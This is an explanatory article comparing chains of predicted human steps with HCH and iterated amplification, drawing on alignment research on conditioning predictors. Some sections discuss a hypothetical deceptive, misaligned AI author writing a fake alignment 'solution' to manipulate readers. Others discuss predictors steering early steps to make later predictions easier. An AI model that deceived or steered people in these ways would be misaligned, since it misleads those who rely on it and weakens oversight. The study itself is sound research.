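# Chains of predicted human steps compared with HCH and iterated amplification

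## What is a chain of predicted human steps meant to imitate?

A chain of predicted human steps is a proposed way of getting hard intellectual work from a language model while asking it only for text a person could have written. The user splits the work into small pieces, has the model predict what a human would write for each piece, and joins the results. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers have discussed older, related schemes since 2016, in which many copies of one person each work briefly on a small question and together answer a large one. These schemes include HCH, factored cognition and iterated amplification. A chain of predicted steps resembles them, but it is motivated by a different worry, about who the model predicts is doing the writing.

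### Predictors and conditioning

Large language models start out as predictors. In pre-training, developers run a network over an enormous body of text and adjust it until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. A solicitor and a ten-year-old will finish the same half-written letter differently, so a model predicts better if it picks up clues about the writer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare a pre-trained model to an author who has to work out the psychology of the characters in a story. They also cite a surprising result of this kind of inference. After researchers trained models to use archaic names for birds, the models began to state that the United States has 38 states, which was true for a while in the late nineteenth century. The archaic names suggest a writer from that period, and the models began to write as that writer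 would on unrelated subjects too.

Conditioning a predictor means choosing the text or observations it is shown so that it predicts a particular kind of continuation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses at length how one might do this safely with very capable models, and includes a small demonstration. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a bare heading that promised a full solution to the AI alignment problem, and it continued with a paragraph explaining that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the same heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution. The model's abilities were the same both times, but the added words made a different kind of document, by a different kind of author, more likely. The researchers acknowledge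 that nobody can tell from the output whether the second text was the model's best attempt at a solution or only a good imitation of a paper that claims to have one.

That difficulty is general, because a user can condition only on observations. Hubinger and colleagues explain this with a camera metaphor. A language model's "camera" is the whole process by which the world becomes training text, including what people post, what a crawler collects, and what a filter lets through. The user can specify that a page carries a respected scientist's name, because a camera could record that, but not that the scientist actually wrote it. The model has to infer which states of the world most probably produced the observation, including who wrote the page. When the most likely author is human, the model is estimating that human's output, and that human is the predicted person.

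Many models in use are no longer plain predictors, because developers train them further to act as assistants. A model whose behaviour comes from training on a task, or on the outputs of some process, is a trained policy, and it need not estimate any particular author's writing. It is an open question how sharply predictors and trained policies differ. Marks and colleagues hold that the further training mostly refines one character, the assistant, which the model still simulates much as it would any other, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

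### Why a superhuman request points to an AI author

One seemingly obvious use of conditioning is to describe a document that is better than anything people have produced, then read the model's prediction of what it contains. But the description is also evidence about the author. Hubinger and colleagues observe that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 almost certainly had exceptional human players, while by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine. The same shift can happen with an essay or a proof.

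Bayes's rule turns this into arithmetic. Suppose that, before taking the description into account, the predictor gives probability 0.0001 to an AI author and 0.9999 to a human one. Suppose too that an AI author would produce a document fitting the description with probability 0.5. Write *h* for the probability that a human author would produce it. The probability of an AI author, given the document, is then

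P(AI | document) = (0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × *h*)

The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them in a real model.

| What the user asks for | *h*, the chance that a human author would produce it | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Good but ordinary human work | 0.001 | about 5% |
| Work at the crossing point | 0.00005 | about 50% |
| Work far beyond what people produce | 0.0000001 | about 99.8% |

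The human explanation gets ten thousand times worse from the top row to the bottom, while nothing about the AI author changes. This leaves the AI explanation, even though it was always unlikely.

An AI author is dangerous if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. If a good predictor is asked for a full solution to alignment dated a year from now, its most likely prediction might be a "solution" written by a deceptive AI to manipulate readers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this matters even if the predictor is not superintelligent and its training data contains no such AI. A person of ordinary ability who tried to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write would also be a poor source of advice. For most of their analysis, they make the deliberately severe assumption that reading such output is always fatal. The table groups all AI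 authors together. If one in ten of the predicted AI authors were misaligned, and aligned and misaligned authors wrote equally good documents, the risk of a misaligned author would be about 0.5% in the top row and 10% in the bottom row.

The low probability in the top row also depends heavily on the starting figure of 0.0001. If that figure is raised to 0.1, which is not far-fetched for text on today's internet, the probability of an AI author for the *ordinary* request rises from 5% to about 98%. Hubinger and colleagues foresaw that as AI systems write more of what is online, any given article becomes more likely to have come from one, even before anyone asks for anything clever. A modest request therefore protects the user only when it comes with conditioning that makes AI authors rare to begin with, such as a date before capable AI existed or a setting in which a disaster has wrecked the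 factories that make computer chips.

Such conditioning has a limit, because the predictor will always assign some probability to a powerful misaligned AI already existing, and such an AI could fake any observations the user specifies. In the formula, this replaces 0.5 with a number near 1, so the crossing point is roughly the prior probability that such an AI exists. If the user asks for something less likely than that, the predictor should expect the AI to be behind it, however many reassuring details the user adds. The details may even make things worse, since each one is another coincidence that the human explanation has to account for.

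Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint that GPT-3.5 infers the likely author of a text from the text itself. After writing a bland essay on the future of AI, the model ended with a line crediting it to "an AI writer". When they asked for the credit at the top, before the essay was written, the model gave the name Sophia. They add that the model had been through further training, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

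A much more careful test gives a mixed result. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six openly available base models (models that have only been pre-trained) and their assistant versions to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two kinds well, with median scores of 1.35 for the chats and 3.70 for the textbook summaries on a scale where zero is guessing. The models' own answers mostly did not separate them well. Ten of the eighteen scores for base models fell below zero, which means those models judged the human texts slightly more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds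 by sixteen, and a strict Bayesian would multiply the final odds by the same factor. The base models' odds changed by a smaller factor, while those of most assistant versions changed by a larger one.

So the sum in the table is an idealisation, and a base model may be slower to switch authors than the sum implies. Anyone who has to use such a model would naturally be reluctant to rely on that for safety, because a predictor in a chain never has to identify who wrote a text.

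The model only has to continue the text, and information that never reaches an explicit answer may still shape the continuation. The test also concerns style more than substance. Word frequencies alone separated the texts about as well as the models' internal states did, but the worry about superhuman requests is about content too good for a human to have written. Assistant models can do better on the narrower task of recognizing their own output. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), an assistant model shown its own output claimed authorship with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and it reliably denied writing famous passages it had memorized.

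### Asking for less

One remedy is to "ask for less". A user who accepts that it is unsafe to request anything beyond likely human work can stay in the upper rows of the table. Hubinger and colleagues, who consider this remedy, also give a practical reason for restraint that applies even to users willing to take more risk. If a model cannot do better than a competent professional, asking it for genius makes an AI author more probable without improving the output. They suggest listing conditions from most to least likely, measuring how output quality improves down the list, and stopping where it no longer improves.

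They hope that careful conditioning can extend the safe range from what a typical person would write to what any conceivable person or group could do, a level they call "max human". Elsewhere they describe this level as whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, say five years. Beyond it, conditioning fails more or less by definition, because the predictor can no longer explain the output as human work. They don't offer the method as a lasting solution, but they hope that work below this ceiling will be enough to help align the next, stronger generation of models.

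People could do far more in five years than a predictor expects a person to have done by this afternoon. A treatise that fifty specialists could finish with enough time and money is under the ceiling, but a page presenting it as complete today is very improbable, and the formula uses that probability. Joining many modest requests is an attempt to bridge this gap. Each request is for something a person might well write in an hour, so each is near the top of the table, and the size of the result comes from the number of requests.

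Hubinger and colleagues discuss a version of this in which runs of the predictor work on different parts of a research problem in parallel. They warn against feeding one run's output into the next, because a body of research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. This is a serious objection to any arrangement in series.

### One question as a tree

A step is a single call to the predictor that asks for work a person could produce in a limited time. A chain is a series of steps, each of which reads the output of earlier ones. In a tree, one step poses sub-questions, others answer them, and the answers are combined on the way back up. A task's decomposition is the way it is divided.

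Take a family wondering whether to sell its second car. The figures are invented.

- **Should the family sell its second car?**
  - What does the car cost in a year? *£2,700*
    - What do insurance and tax come to? *£700*
    - What do fuel and repairs come to? *£1,100*
    - How much value does a car of this age lose in a year? *£900*
  - On how many days would the family miss it? *110*
    - On how many working days do both parents need a car? *90*
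    - On how many weekend days does the same thing happen? *20*
  - What would the family do instead, and at what price? *£1,250 and 75 hours*
    - What does the bus to work cost, and how much longer does it take? *£5 and 50 minutes a day*
    - What does it cost to hire a car for a day? *£40*

The person who works out the car's loss in value needs to know only its make and age. The price of the alternatives depends on the number of days, so the person working it out has to wait for that number from elsewhere in the tree, which makes this part of the tree a chain. The person at the top learns that selling the car would save £1,450 a year and mean spending 75 hours on the bus. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the family values its time and how much they mind the bus.

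A patient adult could do all this alone in an evening. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) work through a much harder question of the same form: which of two designs for a city's public transport is better? They split it into usefulness, cost and risks, then split usefulness into parts that include the needs of particular groups of passengers and a forecast of the number of journeys. They split that forecast again into measuring present use, correcting for faults in the measurements and extrapolating the trend. Waiting to see which design works would take about ten years per data point. They, too, note that combining the answers requires value judgements, for instance about which risks a city should accept.

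### HCH, factored cognition and iterated amplification

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the tree with the same person in every place. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed it in 2016. Suppose a person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine to consult. When Hugh asks what the car costs in a year, the machine gives the answer another Hugh would give after asking further Hughs about insurance and repairs. As a computation, HCH refers to itself and has no bottom level, so any working version has to stop at some depth, as the car tree does after three levels.

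Christiano meant HCH as a precise substitute for the vague notion of what a person would conclude with far more thought than one lifetime allows. He considered it an open question whether HCH would be both capable and faithful to the person's judgement, and these aims are in tension. A cautious Hugh who refuses to act on arguments he cannot follow is more likely to stay true to his own values, but he will also get less done.

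HCH is interesting because of the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that hard thinking can be done through many small, mostly self-contained pieces of work. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes at a computer to find something out and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answers arrive at once, and each has 100 copies of its own. That makes 10,101 people, including you, and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work. The hypothesis is that a year's thinking can still succeed when it is split among people who each spend only 15 minutes on it. Ought's tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, uses "recipe" to mean a program that specifies how to split a task, and presents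 the splitting as a way to make a language model's reasoning explicit enough for people to supervise each part.

Iterated amplification is a training method based on the same idea. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert, H, and a model, X, which at first answers at random. H answers questions with help from several copies of X, and X learns to predict the answers they produce together. The process then repeats with the improved X. In the car example, H first looks up the insurance and the repairs without useful help, and X learns to answer small questions of that kind. Next, H works out the yearly cost by asking X for the individual costs, and X learns to give the total, £2,700, directly. In a later round, H asks X the three middle questions and weighs the replies, and X learns to answer the top question.

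The training half of each round is distillation, in which one model learns to give directly the answers that a slower, many-step process would give. When the new model learns by imitating the assisted person's answers, as it does here, the method is called imitative amplification. If all goes well, the final X approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. X answers without running that tree of copies and may reach its answers in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because working through the pieces one by one can be very inefficient.

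OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, describes the idea as being in its very early stages. Its lay example is defending a computer network, which a person might split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. The experiments were small and used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points. A hand-written procedure took the place of the human. The model X learned these tasks almost as well as a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

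The iterated amplification set-up already included a kind of predicted human. To reduce the work for the human expert, H, researchers trained a second model to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the replies, and used it to produce most of the training data. A chain of predicted steps consists entirely of such predictions. The user changes only the conditioning between steps, without retraining the predictor, and each answer in the car tree is an estimate of what some human author would have written there. If the estimates are good, the tree should behave like a team of people with a quarter of an hour each. If the most likely author of a step is an AI, the tree will contain an AI's answer, which the predicted people further up will read along with the rest.

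The question for the scheme is whether human-level steps can add up to a result that is both better than human and as safe as the steps themselves. It could fail on either count. Ten thousand sensible short answers might add up to no more than one sensible person could have thought of alone, or to something remarkable but less safe than the individual answers.

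## How does the chain differ from HCH as a computation?

HCH and a tree of predicted steps differ as computations, though they look the same on paper. HCH is the solution to an equation with HCH on both sides, which can have one solution, several or none. A tree of predicted steps is an ordinary program that stops when it reaches the bottom of the tree, but the model it calls may predict what the program will return.

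### HCH as an equation

Write H(Q, M) for the answer that a person H gives to a question Q when H may put further questions to a machine M. HCH is any machine that satisfies, for every Q,

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, as paulfchristiano, 2018) gives the same definition in words. It doesn't specify who H is or how long H may think about each question, as Rafael Harth points out in a comment under the post. A careful H with a day per question and an impatient H with ten minutes define different versions of HCH. The time H spends waiting for the copies also can't count toward the limit, or the top person's time would run out before any answers came back.

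Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which H answers questions with access to M. In that notation HCH = Amp(HCH), so HCH is a fixed point of Amp. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). If the process converges, M = Amp(M), so M is also a fixed point. Hubinger adds that training reaches HCH only in an unattainable limit, with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

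The depth-limited version is:

HCH₀(Q) = H(Q), with no machine to consult

HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁)

In the car tree, the person who looks up the insurance is at level 0, the person who adds up the yearly cost is at level 1, and the person who decides about the sale is at level 2. Each level refers only to the one below it, so a depth-limited HCH has exactly one answer to any question, though that answer may not be sensible.

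Another commenter asked Christiano what a tree of ten levels could achieve if each person had a day and ten queries, or about 1.1 billion days of work in total. Christiano guessed that such a tree might start without calculus and reach general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

A depth limit is the same for easy and hard branches. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* instead limits the total number of calls. Each person decides how many of the remaining calls a sub-question may use, and gets back any it doesn't use.

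### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, questions and answers are finite text, and each consultation starts afresh. Strong HCH also allows pointers, which are short labels for text the reader hasn't opened. That text may contain further pointers. In strong HCH, H can also ask a follow-up question of a copy consulted earlier, or tell one copy how to reach another. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. A person with 15 minutes couldn't read the whole list, but could pass on a label for part of it without reading that part.

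Hubinger measured how much this matters in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). Complexity classes group problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The analysis assumes a perfectly trained model and a person who can carry out any computation whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the question. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up, shows that under these assumptions weak HCH can solve every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. Strong HCH can solve every problem a computer can solve at all.

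Each proof is itself a decomposition in which the tree simulates a computer. In Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, each person carries out one step of the computation and passes the computer's entire memory to the next person, so the memory must fit into a question short enough to read. The follow-up avoids this limit because nobody has to hold the whole memory. A person who has to say what the computer is doing at step 900 asks about its state at step 899 and about the few memory cells that matter. Those questions are answered the same way, down to step 0, where the answer is known. In the proof for strong HCH, people pass a pointer to the memory and read one symbol at a time.

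A commenter under the first post objected that real people can't do every polynomial-time task, as the assumption requires, since nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together. The results therefore describe what the tree's structure allows, and a tree of actual people could compute much less.

### Putting a predictor in the person's place

Christiano's post also defines a version built from a prediction algorithm P. With P[…] for P's prediction of whatever is in the brackets, it is

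HCHᴾ(Q) = P[H(Q, HCHᴾ)]

P[HCH(Q)] is P's prediction of what the ideal, endless tree of people would say. In HCHᴾ, by contrast, the predicted person consults P itself, mistakes included. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to give worse predictions but to be easier to build. One reason it would be easier is that a developer can have a real person consult P and record the answer, whereas nobody has ever seen an answer from HCH.

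Harth suggests building HCH up in levels. Level 0 is P's learned prediction of the person working alone. Each later level must be P's learned prediction of the person consulting the level before. Harth describes it as a prediction of the level before, but taken literally, that would make every level a copy of level 0. Each level needs its own round of training, so the infinite limit can't be reached.

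A chain of predicted steps involves no such training. Write P(C, Q) for the text that the predictor produces when the user shows it the question Q and some conditioning C that makes a human author likely. A chain of *n* steps is then

a₁ = P(C, Q)

aₙ = P(C, Q, aₙ₋₁)

Ought describes the same arrangement with real people, each of whom gets the problem, the number of calls left and the previous person's partial answer. A tree of predicted steps is

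T₀(Q) = P(C, Q)

Tₙ(Q) = P(C, Q, q₁, Tₙ₋₁(q₁), …, qₖ, Tₙ₋₁(qₖ))

where an earlier call has supplied the sub-questions q₁ to qₖ. For the yearly cost of the car, the predictor sees the question, the three sub-questions and the figures £700, £1,100 and £900, and continues with £2,700.

This is nearly the definition of HCHₙ with P in place of H, but one person in HCH becomes at least two predictions here. In HCH, the person who asks about the insurance also reads the reply and remembers why they asked. In the predictor tree, one call writes the sub-questions and another combines the answers, with only the text to connect them. The two calls may also predict different authors, because C describes a kind of person and HCH specifies an individual. Ought faces a similar problem with human workers and proposes handing the task to a new worker after each sub-question. This loses whatever the first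 worker didn't write down, so Ought would let workers leave notes.

HCHᴾ also puts the self-reference in the prediction itself, since P must predict a person who is reading P's own answers. In the tree, the recursion is in the user's program, and each call is an ordinary prediction of how a document continues. The document can present £700 as a colleague's figure without mentioning any machine.

The limits on ability differ too. Christiano notes that HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, because each of its answers is one of P's predictions. A tree that actually runs its sub-steps can do better than any single call, much as a person can multiply longer numbers with pencil and paper than in their head.

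Developers already run programs of this shape with trained policies. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model writes code that cuts a piece out of a long text and sends it either to a plain call, for jobs such as summarising, or to a full recursive call that can divide the piece further. The code can refer to text by name before any model has read it, which is close to how pointers work in strong HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal definition much like the HCH equation, with a text generator in place of H. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this kind of system as one where the running model sees only the sub-problem it is working on and passes only its answer back to the parent. These systems share the form of HCH, but they don't require a step to be what a person would have written.

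| Construction | What a step is | Does a live person take part? | Who divides the task? | Does training use the outputs? | What passes between steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | A person answers one question with the help of copies | Only in the definition, since nobody can run it | The person | No | Text; in strong HCH, also pointers and follow-up questions |
| Imitative amplification | A person answers with the help of the current model | Yes, or a trained stand-in, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues | The person | Yes, in every round | Text within a round, and the trained model from one round to the next |
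| Chain of predicted steps | The predictor continues a document as a human author would | No | Usually the user, who sets the order of the steps | No | The notes so far |
| Tree of predicted steps | The same | No | The predicted person or the user's program | No | Sub-questions, answers and any notes the program copies |
| Recursive language model | A trained policy works on one sub-problem | No | The model | Not by definition | The returned answer, and in some systems stored text that code can open |

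### When the equation has one solution

The HCH equation has exactly one solution if every sub-question is simpler than the question it helps answer. To make this precise, give each question a whole number, its rank, and suppose that H only asks questions of lower rank than the one H is answering. H answers rank-0 questions without asking any sub-questions, so their answers depend only on H and are unique. Answers at rank 1 depend only on H and on answers at rank 0, so they are also unique, and the same reasoning applies at every higher rank. The proof for exponential time uses this argument, with the step number as part of the rank.

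Without such an ordering, the equation may not pick out an answer. Suppose that a parent in the car-owning family could take a job across town that pays £6,000 a year more, and that no bus goes there. Someone puts two questions to HCH:

- **K:** Should the family keep the second car?
- **J:** Should the parent take the job?

When H receives K, H reasons that the car is worth keeping only for the job, asks the machine J, and repeats its answer. When H receives J, H reasons that the job is possible only with the car, asks K, and repeats that answer. The equation becomes

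HCH(K) = HCH(J) and HCH(J) = HCH(K)

"Yes" to both and "no" to both are each solutions to the equation. Keeping the car costs £2,700 a year, while managing without it costs £1,250. The first solution therefore leaves the family £3,300 a year better off and the second leaves it £1,250 worse off, but the equation contains no reason to choose the first.

Limiting the depth produces an answer but no good reason for it. Suppose H, working alone, would guess "no" to K and "yes" to J.

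| Depth | Keep the car? | Take the job? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |

The advice flips with each added level and is inconsistent at every depth. If H had guessed "no" to both questions at the bottom level, the answer to both would have been "no" at every depth. The equation can also have no solution in definite answers, as would happen if H answered J with the opposite of the machine's answer to K. Random answers would still work in that case, because the equation holds for both questions if each answer is "yes" half the time.

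H can remove the difficulty with a better decomposition, by asking what each combination of car and job would cost or earn and then comparing the combinations. Answering those questions doesn't require a recommendation, so they don't lead back to K or J.

Vaniver, another commenter on Christiano's post, observes that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, each one goes from Hugh to Hugh forever and nobody does any work. Vaniver suggests sending a record of the earlier questions along with each new one, so that a person can notice when the questions repeat and report being stuck.

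Circles can also allow worse answers than bad advice about cars. The commenter who asked about ten levels imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A machine that always returned this text would satisfy the equation, provided that H always consults the machine before replying. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the questions are not well-founded, meaning that they need not lead down to questions H can answer alone. He wrote that if one of these solutions is bad, someone has to rule it out. Strict ranks exclude the universal answer because H answers the lowest-ranked questions without consulting anything.

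Trained systems run into a practical form of this problem. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* leaves the output undefined if the calls never return, and its experiments cap the number of iterations. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports that accuracy fell when recursive language models went deeper, and that some models made long series of sub-calls to recheck finished work. DeepSeek v3.2 spent over 12 minutes on a single query at depth two and then failed to give the answer in the required form. These programs do eventually stop, so they are not truly circular, but they show that a model that chooses its own sub-questions may not make them simpler.

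### A predictor that foresees its own answers

A user's program can enforce ranks by counting down levels and allowing no further questions at the bottom. If each call faithfully estimates what some person would write, the resulting tree of calls behaves like a depth-limited HCH. The estimates may stop being faithful if the predictor infers that its input includes its own output.

Hubinger and colleagues think this is a real possibility, because models normally generate text by taking in their own output, and recognising such text may be easier than making it indistinguishable from human writing. A predictor that takes itself to be the author has no independent fact to be right or wrong about. If it is writing the text and gives a continuation probability *p*, the continuation has probability *p*, so every prediction is a fixed point. This undermines the first step of the argument from ranks,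 which relied on H's judgement to settle the simplest questions.

Hubinger and colleagues consider this a minor problem. They argue that developers will have to fix it anyway, because a model that can say anything is useless. They worry more about predictors that account for how their predictions affect the world, including through self-fulfilling prophecies, which come true because someone made them.

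Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the actual chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true in the sense that f(p) = p. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. This score is the usual training objective for language models with its sign reversed.

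| Forecast of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.25 |

The score does not distinguish between a safe bank and a probable collapse, because both are equally predictable. It penalises only the uncertain case in the middle. The best-scoring forecast, in the last row, slightly overstates the chance of a run, because doing so makes readers' behaviour easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. When a question has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a step in a chain has an enormous number of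 possible continuations.

A language model might not behave like the forecaster in the last row. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model's predictions have never influenced the historical text it trains on, so training does not teach it to account for its influence. Training does not teach it to ignore that influence either, so its behaviour depends on how it generalises. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that several other procedures, including repeated retraining on the results of earlier forecasts, lead to fixed points or close to them. This would remove the exaggeration, but the forecast could still settle at either 10% or 90%. In the bank example, retraining moves a starting forecast of 50% down to 10% and one of 70% up to 90%.

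Chains give a predictor particular scope for this kind of influence. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues warn that when a model's output is fed back in as input, a more goal-directed model might choose early predictions that make the later ones easier. On the car question, the model could write in an early step that the arguments are evenly balanced. Almost any family would then leave things as they are, so the remaining steps would be easy to predict. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that even a purely myopic predictor, which makes each output the best prediction it can and ignores later ones, might behave this way if it could not tell which step it was predicting, or if it was willing to cooperate with other copies of itself.

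Imitative amplification has the same weakness. Hubinger notes that a non-myopic model might simplify its answers, making them less useful, so that the person consulting it is easier to predict.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. One is to condition on a world in which nobody looks at the predictor's output. To make such a world less strange, people could commit in advance to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. In a chain, the assumption that nobody looks is false because the next step reads the output. Another approach is to predict only the past, which a prediction cannot change, though a model might still assume that every possible past must lead to its own existence. They would also like a "consequence-blind" model, which never considers how a prediction affects whether it comes true, but they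 don't know how to train one reliably. They conclude that the user probably has to condition on a world with no powerful AI, since other predictors could otherwise bring the problem back by anticipating this one. For a chain, that means presenting each earlier output as a person's notes and hoping that the predictor accepts them as such.

### Is it harmful to predict the end of the process?

Hubinger and colleagues offer an argument that foresight could be harmless in imitative amplification. If a model partway through training begins to predict what the finished process will produce, it is predicting a result the developers were going to get anyway. This should be no worse than continuing to train, and it might save time. If the result is unsafe, the problem is in amplification itself.

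Their first reservation is that the model might predict something other than a human step, such as the output of a hostile superintelligence pretending to take part in the process. One such prediction could corrupt every later round, because any model predicting the final result would have to account for the superintelligence's influence on it.

The second reservation is that early predictions may change the result they are predicting. In theory, if every sub-question is a strict reduction of the original, amplification has only one fixed point and early predictions cannot change it. In practice, people will not always produce such sub-questions, and training stops at a finite depth. There may then be several fixed points, and the early models' predictions would determine which one the process reaches. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the outcome could be very unsafe if those predictions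 favour whatever makes the world predictable.

The argument applies less well to a chain of predicted steps. A chain does not train on its outputs, so a bad prediction cannot change the model's weights and thereby affect unrelated tasks. A step may still skip ahead and predict the whole chain's conclusion. If that prediction is exactly right, the user gets the same conclusion sooner, but without the intermediate work that would have led to it. If it is wrong, later steps treat it as a colleague's finding and may build on it until the chain reaches the same wrong conclusion.

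Strict reduction also helps here. A step that finds the price of car insurance can do little to steer the final decision, and someone can check its answer against a quotation. A step that assesses how the investigation is going can influence the decision much more. A user who wants the chain to behave like a depth-limited HCH therefore has reason to prefer narrow questions whose answers do not depend on what later steps will produce, and to keep forecasts of the final result out of the notes.

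## How closely does a predicted step match a real person?

HCH assumes a perfect imitation of a person, but a language model's prediction of what a person would write can be wrong. Researchers have measured these errors, mostly because they hope to use models in place of survey respondents and experimental subjects.

A model can resemble people in several ways. On the car question, it could estimate what share of families in this position would sell, or whether one particular parent would put up with 50 extra minutes a day on the bus. It could also write out the two hours of work in which a transport planner prices the alternatives, including the false starts and the checking. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, an opinion poll could measure the share of families who would sell with perfect accuracy and still contain none of their reasoning.

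### The average of a population

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, ICLR 2026) is the broadest test of population averages. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes. Every item is a single multiple-choice question, and the model must predict how a described group's answers divide among the options.

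The score uses total variation distance (TVD), the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the prediction to be exactly right:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split))

Suppose 70% of families would keep the car and 30% would sell it. An even split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is wrong by 10 points and scores 50. A model that predicts 90% and 10% scores 0, although it has picked the right majority. (Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each dataset, because a question with nearly even answers would otherwise distort the result.)

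The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even split. Claude's results varied greatly by subject. It scored 67.2 on a set of American opinion questions, 5.5 on choices between gambles, and −38.2 on one set of moral dilemmas. On the two datasets of factual questions, which are closer to the work of a chain, it scored 56.8 and 53.0. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) also reports better results for attitudes than for behaviour, with average scores of 65.9 and 56.1 out of 100.

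Larger models predicted people better, but the gain was roughly logarithmic, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the model's size. Letting models reason for longer didn't help. Claude's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46, and Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the answers too rational to match people's quick choices. Predictions also got worse when models were given a narrower group to predict, most of all for groups defined by religious practice, though the test deliberately used questions on which groups differ.

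Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Across 13 pairs of models, it raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but lowered them where people disagree most. Hu and colleagues argue that this happens because pre-training penalises a model for ruling out anything people actually write, while later training rewards it for settling on one good response.

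This is awkward for a chain, which needs a predictor, because the best purely pre-trained model scored only 15.90. The tuned models also had an easier way to answer. They could state percentages for the whole group, while a step in a chain has to produce one continuation, as one author would.

The models in SimBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones predict surveys well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, had a TVD of about 0.06 on opinion surveys, meaning it misplaced about 6 of every 100 respondents. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 80.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

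### One person's answers

A "digital twin" is a model set up to answer new questions as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built them for 1,052 American adults. Each person did a two-hour interview with an AI, filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read a person's interview and survey answers and then predicted answers it had not seen. The participants repeated the questions two weeks later, which shows how well a person's first answers predict their later ones.

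*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, using *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of about 2,000 people who had each answered more than 500 questions. Digital twins built from this dataset had looked promising on questions held back from it. Peng and colleagues invited the people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked their twins the same questions, mostly using GPT-4.1.

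The largest project predicts what experimental subjects will do next from their earlier behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing.

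| Study | What the model predicts | Result | Comparison | People predicting themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
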